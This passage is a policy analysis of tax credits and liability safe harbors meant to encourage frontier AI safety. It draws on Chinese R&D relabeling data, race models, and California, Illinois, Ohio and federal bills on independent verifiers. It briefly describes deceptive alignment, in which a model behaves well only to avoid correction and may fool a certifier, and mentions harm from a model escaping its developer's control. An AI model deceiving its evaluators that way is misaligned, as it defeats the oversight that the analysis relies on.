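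The political case for incentives, that Congress won't accept new rules, may also be weakening. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating in September whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

### Paying for spending or for a certificate

A research credit pays for inputs, so a developer that spends $40 million on useless safety research gets the same credit as one that spends $40 million well. The input contract in Karnataka at least specified which steps providers should take. Because the developer still pays 75% of the cost, it has little reason to waste money outright, but it does have a reason to choose safety research that also helps it sell products.

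The requirement to publish gives developers a reason not to claim the credit for commercially valuable findings. Arbel notes that a company that shares a safety technique bears the cost of developing it while competitors use it for free. The credit would therefore be left for work that the market rewards less, which is roughly what a public subsidy should fund.

The buyers' credit rewards certification. Arbel suggests that customers of a certified AI service might get back 10% of the price of each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge. If customers spent $10 billion a year on certified services, the government would pay $1 billion, regardless of how much the developers had spent on safety. A developer without a certificate would be at a serious disadvantage, so this incentive could be much stronger than the research credit.

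The credit would give developers a reason to do only what the certifier checks. If every major developer qualified, none would have an advantage over the others, but the government would keep paying 10% of the bill, much as the NHS paid family doctors, nearly all of whom met their targets. The credit would also make AI cheaper to use, so developers would sell more of it and have more money for making models more capable.

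Arbel's precedent is the tax credit for energy-efficient products, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign what they sold in the United States. A laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but Arbel wants the AI certificate to cover resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid being corrected. Such a model might also behave well for the certifier. He accepts that nobody has a complete set of criteria yet and would start with common-sense requirements, updating them once or twice a year.

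Taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers comes closest to paying for outcomes. In a review of the 2025 draft, the tax scholar Narotzki explains that a company would have to return the benefits if its AI later caused a significant safety failure. A developer could lose only what it had received, which would be small compared with the damage from a catastrophe. It could avoid even that risk by not claiming the benefits. Developers that did claim them would also have a reason to hide failures.

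### The baseline problem

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its credit to reward research that developers wouldn't have done anyway, so it requires them to spend more than they did the previous year. But the memo doesn't say whether the 25% applies only to the increase or to all of a developer's research spending once the total exceeds the previous year's. The table shows both readings for a developer that spent $100 million last year.

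| Spending this year | Credit on the increase only | Credit on all spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| $101 million | $0.25 million | $25.25 million |
| $200 million | $25 million | $50 million |

If a 25% credit applies only to the increase in spending over the previous year, the real subsidy is far below 25%. Suppose a developer whose safety budget grows every year considers spending an extra $100 million this year. The extra spending earns a $25 million credit now, but it also raises next year's baseline by $100 million, which reduces next year's credit by $25 million. At a 10% discount rate, that reduction is equivalent to losing $22.7 million today. The net gain is about $2.3 million, or 2.3% of the extra spending.

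This reading also rewards uneven spending. A developer that spends $100 million every year earns nothing, while one that alternates between $50 million and $150 million spends the same total but earns $25 million every second year. A developer might be able to create this pattern just by changing when it pays a few large computing bills.

If all spending earns credit, the developer gains most by barely passing the baseline. In the table, the first extra $1 million brings in $25.25 million. The developer's best plan may be to increase its safety budget slightly each year, because a large increase would make the next year's baseline harder to pass. In a year when it can't pass the baseline, it may as well cut safety spending sharply and start again from a lower level.

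Haykel's example fits the second reading. A hypothetical developer spends $40 million on qualifying research, and 25% of the full amount is $10 million. But he then describes the $10 million as untaxed income, which would make it a deduction rather than a credit. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a $10 million deduction saves $2.1 million. A company making a loss would save nothing right away under either version, so Haykel suggests the credit could be refundable, meaning the government would pay it in cash.

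A developer can also exceed the baseline while devoting a smaller share of its research budget to safety. Suppose the budget doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion and the share for safety falls from 5% to 4%. Safety spending rises from $50 million to $80 million, which earns $7.5 million under the first reading and $20 million under the second. The group objected that developers spend too little on safety compared with capability, yet this company would receive a subsidy while making that imbalance worse.

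Congress could fix the baseline at one past year's spending, which would restore the full 25% incentive. But in a fast-growing industry, nearly all spending would soon exceed it, and the government would pay for a lot of research that would have happened anyway. Congress could instead base the credit on safety's share of the research budget. That would match the complaint better, but a developer could raise the share by reclassifying its research.

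### Calling ordinary research safety research

Such relabeling is the tax counterpart of upcoding, because a developer can move a project from one heading to another without changing the work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it more useful and may make it safer. A developer that relabels $100 million of existing research can earn a $25 million credit by doing some paperwork, the same credit it would earn by spending $100 million on new safety research.

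Tax authorities already have trouble with simpler questions about AI research. The ordinary US research credit covers some payments for computers, but only if somebody else owns and operates them. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* argues that a company should not lose the credit because it has reserved part of another firm's data center. An inspector can find out who owns a data center more easily than what the computing was for, since the same chips can run both safety and capability experiments.

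The best evidence on relabeling comes from China, where companies that spent enough on research paid 15% corporate tax instead of 25%. Large companies had to spend at least 3% of their sales on research, medium-sized ones 4% and small ones 6%. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses about 1.2 million yearly tax records of manufacturers from 2008 to 2011.

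A large company with sales of 1 billion yuan and a profit of 100 million could cut its tax bill by 10 million yuan by reaching the 3% threshold. If it already spent 2.9% of sales on research, it would need to spend only another 1 million yuan.

Many companies reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their size, but companies did not cluster in the same way at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies had their own low tax rates until 2008 and began to cluster at 3% only after losing those rates. The tax cut was therefore almost certainly the cause of the clustering. It raised reported research spending by about 25% in 2011 among large companies close enough to the threshold to respond.

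Some of this research was real. Chinese accounts count research as an administrative expense, along with things like travel and office equipment, so Chen and colleagues estimated how much was real by looking at the other administrative expenses. These dropped suddenly just above the threshold. For large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Companies had probably moved ordinary expenses under the research heading.

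Chen and colleagues then modeled how companies choose between doing research and relabeling other expenses as research, and fitted the model to the data for large companies. They estimated that 24.2% of the research reported by companies that responded to the tax cut was relabeled. The share ranged from about 4% at the low end to 42% at the high end, and was highest among companies with few good research opportunities. The typical company still increased its real research by about 16%. Some of the drop in other expenses may reflect real changes or better bookkeeping, but assuming that a quarter of the drop did made little difference to the other estimates.

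All this happened even though companies had to apply for the lower rate and undergo a special audit. An ordinary research credit is open to every company, so the tax authority has to spread its audits across more of them. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare the Chinese scheme with a 20% credit on spending above a baseline, similar to the American one. The last column shows lost tax revenue relative to the increase in real research, so a lower number means better value.

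| Policy | Share of reported research relabeled | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese threshold | 24.2% | 2.5 |
| Ordinary credit | None | 0.15 |
| Ordinary credit | 13.85% | 2.5 |
| Ordinary credit | About 24% | 4.13 |

Widespread cheating turns an ordinary tax credit from excellent value into poor value. Suppose a developer did $100 million of safety research last year and does $105 million this year, but reports $138 million because 24% of the reported total is other work relabeled as safety research. A 25% credit on the reported increase costs $9.5 million, nearly twice the $5 million spent on new research.

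These numbers may not carry over to AI. There are only a few frontier developers, so the government could audit each of them closely, which should reduce relabeling. But it is much harder for an auditor to tell safety research from capability research than to spot the office costs that the Chinese companies passed off as research. This difficulty probably matters more than the number of companies.

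Arbel, who supports the credits, calls relabeling the most serious objection to subsidizing safety research and says the full article sets out attestation and audit procedures to deal with it. He also argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially given the risk to their reputations. But a developer can relabel its existing work without an elaborate scheme or any change in what it does. It only has to describe that work generously, and $25 million is enough to make that worthwhile.

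*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a 2025 draft summarized on Arbel's website, proposes detailed documentation of safety work and reliance on industry benchmarks and the tax authority's experience with research claims. Documentation would help against invented projects, but less against real projects mislabeled as safety work. The tax authority's experience is mostly in deciding whether something is research, and Narotzki warns that its staff may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI. Benchmarks would bring back the problems of paying for test scores.

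According to Narotzki, the draft deals with imperfect measurement by starting with broad but verifiable categories of spending and refining them later, since waiting for perfect measures would favor capability research. That is a fair argument for starting, but broad categories are also the easiest to abuse. The requirement to publish may be the better safeguard, because outside researchers could read what the government had paid for and object if it wasn't about safety.

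### When cheaper research makes AI more dangerous

Even if every developer claimed honestly, a subsidy could fail to make AI safer. A developer that saves money on safety research can spend the savings on capability, and its rivals may respond by cutting corners to keep up. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model such a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

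performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the basic version, each developer may also cause a disaster that hurts every developer, and its chance of not causing one is safety ÷ (1 + safety). The number θ describes how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

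If the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely when θ is below α/β and more likely when θ is above it. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles the computing it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, the extra performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes, and the chance falls to 88.3%. Nobody knows the true value of θ for advanced AI.

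This result is about a subsidy that developers can spend on anything. The ordinary research credit is fairly close to that, since it also covers capability research. If θ is high, making that credit more generous for AI companies could increase the danger.

Jensen and colleagues also asked which developer a government should subsidize if it could choose.

- A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to concentrate on safety. This assumes that the reward for winning is fixed. If better performance is worth more even without rivals, the developer will keep pursuing it. A smaller subsidy can make things worse.
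- Subsidizing the developer that is better at producing performance tends to be safer than subsidizing its rival when θ is high, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure to cut corners. When θ is very high, it may be best to subsidize nobody.
- Subsidizing a developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve is better than subsidizing a rival that thinks it is very easy, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views are closer together, it can be better to help the less cautious one.

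The last result depends on defining the cautious developer as the one that would suffer more from a disaster. That developer won't give up much safety to keep up with a subsidized rival, but the careless one will, so it can sometimes be safer to give the careless developer a comfortable lead. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values and did not prove them mathematically.

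A tax credit open to everyone can't favor one developer, but it can be limited to safety. A summary of follow-up work with Trager and Emery-Xu, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three such policies. All three generally did better than a subsidy for computing that developers could use as they liked. Subsidizing only safety research was the weakest. The other two, which could be significantly more effective, were subsidizing all of a developer's spending if an auditor certified that the developer would reach a set level of safety, and penalizing developers that fell short.

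This favors the buyers' credit over the research credit, because the buyers' credit also depends on a certificate. But the model assumes that the auditor can tell how safe a developer's system will be. The Chinese evidence comes from a setting where the authorities couldn't fully check even what a company spent its money on, and safety is harder to check than spending.

### Reward or punishment

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments in a different model. In each round of a race, a developer either takes precautions or skips them. A developer that skips them pays nothing and moves s times as fast, but risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Developers tend to copy their most successful rivals.

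If all developers skip precautions, they progress s times as fast and on average do better than if all were careful, unless the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But developers switch to taking precautions only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer always beats a careful one to the prize. If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, all the developers would do better if they were all careful, but more and more of them skip precautions.

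In that middle range, Han and colleagues found that punishing careless developers usually reduced carelessness at least as much as rewarding careful ones. Rewards did better only when they cost the giver a lot but sped up the recipient by much more. When the risk was below 33%, strong punishment made developers careful even though the group would have gained more from speed, and rewards did not cause this harm. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards safer when the size of the risk is unknown, and punishment stronger when the risk is clearly high.

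The rewards and punishments in the model differ from tax credits in two ways. They come from rival developers, who slow themselves down to help or hinder one another. They also act directly on speed, while a tax credit provides money that a company may or may not use to go faster. Because the size of the risk from AI is very uncertain, the model seems to support tax credits, but these differences weaken that support.

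The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, which is why carelessness is the better choice in the model whenever the risk is below 33%. If a disaster would also harm the public, as supporters of a subsidy fear, precautions are worth taking at much lower levels of risk, and there is much less reason to worry that punishment will make developers too careful.

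## Safe harbors from liability

A safe harbor costs the government almost nothing. The burden falls on people injured by an AI system, who lose some of their ability to sue the developer. California and Illinois both considered such a shield for AI developers but passed laws without one.

### Four degrees of protection

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. Normally the hospital has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A safety certificate from an IVO could affect the case in four ways, listed from strongest to weakest.

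| Protection | Effect of the certificate | If the hospital can prove carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The hospital can't hold the developer liable for this kind of harm | The developer still wins, unless the law makes an exception |
| Affirmative defense | The developer wins if it proves that it held a valid certificate | The developer still wins |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes reasonable care until the hospital disproves it | The hospital can win |
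| Evidence | The jury weighs the certificate along with everything else | The hospital can win |

Immunity and an affirmative defense differ mainly in procedure, since a developer can easily prove that it holds a certificate. A presumption of reasonable care is much weaker than either and may change little, because the hospital already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case. The presumption becomes powerful when the law also requires stronger proof or limits what the hospital can use to overcome it.

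### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, but State Senator Jerry McNerney turned it into an AI bill. Under his first version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have been an affirmative defense against claims for injury or property damage. The next version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

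McNerney then dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission to set standards for AI auditors. Technology trade associations opposed this version too. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to cover every industry that uses AI, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). The final law gives the work to an existing state agency instead of a commission.

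Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 9, 2026. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This probably adds little, because courts commonly let companies show that they followed an industry standard. The sentence also refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result, so a victim could try to use an audit against a developer that had ignored the auditor's warnings.

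The agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary and the first of its kind in the nation.

Another California bill, AB 316, bars a company that made or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously (University of San Diego letter, 2025).

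### Illinois considers a shield and passes an audit law

The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) offered much stronger protection. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI (2025) had asked California to accept similar commitments as compliance with the state's AI rules, though that request concerned regulation, not lawsuits.

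The bill defined critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). A careless developer could therefore have been liable for an accident that seriously injured 50 people but not for one that seriously injured 500. The shield covered the disasters that supporters of a safety subsidy most want to prevent. In return, the developer had to publish documents, including a safety plan that the bill had no way of enforcing.

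In April 2026, OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Two law professors, Anat Lior and Gabriel Weil, criticized it to Munis. Lior said that companies doing very dangerous things are typically liable whatever their state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set a very low standard. Weil objected that developers would get nearly total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

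Most of the public may have agreed with them. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, as saying that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But the group's description of the question doesn't mention anything companies would do in return, so the poll is weak evidence about support for a stricter bargain.

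OpenAI changed its position in May. It told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315. On May 22, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, the last action on the legislature's record.

SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, made Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't give victims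 a new right to sue.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2%, about as small a share as the typical nursing facility lost under Medicare's program. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audits also check whether a developer has kept to its own published framework. A developer that promises little will find it easier to pass. Even so, an outsider has to check what the company did, whereas SB 3444 would have rewarded it for publishing a plan.

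### Proposals in Congress and Ohio

The federal RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) would cover a narrower group of cases. A developer would be immune from liability for its AI product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training, testing and limitations, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures.

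If an AI tool missed a tumor on a scan, for example, the patient could not sue the tool's developer but might still sue the doctor. The developer would lose its immunity if it had been reckless, or if the harm was caused by its failure to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious problem. One weakness is that the bill's standard for a model card depends partly on what other developers publish, so a developer could publish less if its competitors did. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

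As introduced in the 2025–26 session, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a very strong but rebuttable presumption protecting the developer of a certified model against claims involving the specific risks that the IVO had verified. For example, a certificate for hacking risks would not protect the developer in a lawsuit about biological weapons.

To overcome the presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The victim would also have to prove particular kinds of misconduct, such as recklessness, misleading the IVO or failing to make a correction that the IVO had ordered. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough, so a developer could still win after carelessly leaving out a precaution that the IVO had never asked for. In practice, this presumption is closer to immunity than to the presumption California considered.

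The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. The act would give the IVO, but not the developer, immunity from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law.

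However, the act would override state laws on AI audits and safety disclosures. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's SB 315 as one of these laws. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, and it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

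### How a shield can change a decision about safety

Suppose a developer can spend $3 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $10 million to $5 million, so the precaution is worth taking for society. Whether it pays for the developer depends on how much of the harm the developer expects to pay for:

developer's saving = share of harm it expects to pay × 0.5% × $1 billion

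The shares in the table are assumptions for illustration.

| Legal rule | Share of harm the developer expects to pay | Saving | Gain after paying for the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 100% | $5 million | $2 million |
| Presumption that victims can usually overcome | 70% | $3.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Presumption that victims can rarely overcome | 20% | $1 million | −$2 million |
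| Immunity | 0% | $0 | −$3 million |

The precaution stops being profitable for the developer once the share falls below 60%. A developer with immunity loses money by taking the precaution, unless the certificate requires it. In that case, the developer has a strong reason to take it, because spending $3 million removes $10 million in expected liability. A safe harbor therefore shifts the decision about which precautions are worthwhile from the developer to the verifier.

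That could be an improvement where liability already works badly. A company with only $200 million can't pay for a $1 billion disaster. Even under full liability, the precaution saves it at most 0.5% of $200 million, or $1 million, so it won't spend the $3 million. It might spend the money to get a certificate that required the precaution. Even the richest developers have this problem if the possible disaster is large enough.

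But the verifier has to apply the right standard. The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the model in this example brought $10 billion in benefits, it would easily pass without the precaution, because the expected harm is only $10 million. A negligence court can apply a stricter test by asking whether one more precaution would have been worth its cost. The act doesn't appear to shield developers from lawsuits, so they could still be held to that test. A safe harbor that used the act's definition would free them from it.

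### The case for opt-in certification

In an influential 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that government license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers each year. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless or deceitful, and the government could revoke the license of a negligent private body.

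Ball mainly worries that courts would otherwise set AI safety policy one lawsuit at a time, after harm has happened. A developer can't easily predict whether a jury will blame it for a crime someone else commits with its model. Private bodies could tell it in advance what to do, and could update their standards faster than a legislature can. This argument is strongest for misuse, where responsibility is most uncertain, and weaker for harm that a model causes by escaping its developer's control.

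Critics worry that developers would do only what the certificate requires, which would leave out a lot because safety tests are so limited. Developers might also choose the most lenient verifier. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, so with fewer lawsuits, outsiders would learn less about what went wrong.

Ball's proposal to withdraw licenses would address part of the leniency problem, but only if the government can recognize a lenient verifier before a disaster. Illinois has shown that a state can require outside audits without taking away anyone's right to sue. A liability shield is easier to justify if it persuades developers to accept standards stricter than a legislature would impose, which SB 3444 did not attempt.

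### Safe harbors for doctors

Maine tried a similar bargain with doctors in the 1990s. Doctors in a few specialties could join a project in which following an official guideline was an affirmative defense against malpractice claims. Patients could not use the guidelines as evidence against participating doctors. Doctors hardly ever used the defense, and state insurance officials found no measurable effect on claims, settlements or insurance premiums.

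In *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be To Improve Patient Safety* (2014), Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 Oregon malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and judged that a safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in only about 1% of them. A safe harbor helps a doctor only if a guideline covers the situation and the doctor followed it. Kachalia and colleagues thought the larger benefit might come from encouraging doctors to follow guidelines, but reviewing old claims can't test whether a safe harbor would have led more doctors to do so.

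Other research suggests that doctors do respond to the legal standard courts apply. Some states switched from judging doctors against others in the same area to judging them against a national standard. The economist Michael Frakes found in 2013 that this closed 30% to 50% of the gap between local and national rates of various treatments, but patients' health did not change. A legal standard can evidently change what people do without making anyone safer, so the content of an AI certificate matters at least as much as the size of the reward for it.

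The best medical evidence for a liability shield comes from US military hospitals, where active-duty service members can't sue over negligent care. Frakes and Jonathan Gruber reported in 2019 that this immunity seemed to reduce hospital spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. A 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most studies showed no link between greater malpractice risk and better care.

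Shielding AI developers from lawsuits may do more damage than shielding doctors, even if the threat of lawsuits does little to improve medical care. Insurance pays most malpractice awards, and a study of New York hospitals estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. A billion-dollar AI disaster would be hard to overlook, and the developer would probably have to pay much of the cost itself. Doctors also treat their patients in person and have professional reasons to be careful, while most victims of an AI disaster would be strangers to the developer.

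### Who verifies, and who pays

A verifier that loses money by failing its clients has a reason to pass them. California's law addresses the most obvious form of this problem, fees that depend on the result. When the state agency decides whether to designate an IVO, it must consider whether the IVO avoids contracts with such fees. The IVO may still accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses. The FRONTIER Act bans similar contracts for its annual compliance audits.

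These rules don't stop a developer from switching verifiers. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If it gives the developer a failing result in the first year and the developer switches, the verifier loses $8 million in future fees, even though no single fee depended on the result.

A two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, shows how much this can matter. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed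 several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

Paying verifiers for every problem they find could also backfire. Bova and colleagues modeled a market of private AI regulators in *Both eyes open* (2023). They warn that if regulators are paid only for catching unsafe behavior, developers will learn to behave when regulators are watching closely. The regulators then find little, earn little and have less reason to invest in better methods. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behavior they should have caught.

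The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. Ohio's bill is harsher. An IVO would generally lose its license if a model it had verified caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, even if the IVO had done good work. Such a rule might make IVOs avoid risky developers, as some surgeons avoided very sick patients. In AI this could be useful, since a developer that no IVO would accept could not get the shield.

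Neither penalty will apply often if the government waits for disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% per year, a careless verifier could easily work for decades before one of its clients caused one. The government therefore needs to recheck some of the verifiers' work, as inspectors did in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official do this by ordering a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding.

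Verifiers also need to see what the developer knows. Under arrangements Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives other evaluators less access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

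These terms are reasonable for voluntary research but would be a weak basis for taking away victims' rights. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed that the parts a company withholds can matter. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could see the full assessment even if the public version were redacted. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has itself proposed that the law give evaluators unredacted risk reports and access to a developer's most capable models. The company also suggested paying evaluators from government or pooled funds.

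### Which developers would opt in

A safe harbor is worth most to the developers most likely to need it. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion disaster and a careless one has a 2% chance. Immunity saves the careful developer $1 million a year in expected liability and the careless one $20 million. If certification costs $2 million a year and requires no real changes, only the careless developer will get certified, and it will then have less reason to improve.

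If a stricter certificate requires the careless developer to spend an extra $10 million on safety, the developer still comes out ahead by joining, and the public gets that safety spending in return for the liability protection. If the extra spending is $30 million, the developer will stay out and remain fully liable. The verifier therefore has to set a standard high enough to require real improvement but low enough that careless developers still want the certificate.

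California's final law offers so little legal benefit that this kind of selection is unlikely. The developers with most reason to join are those whose customers or insurers want a certificate, or who already let outsiders assess them. Illinois will require large developers to have an audit from 2028, and California's agency must accept similar audits where practicable, so these developers could join at little extra cost. As with Premier's volunteer hospitals, a good record among those that join wouldn't show that joining had made them safer.
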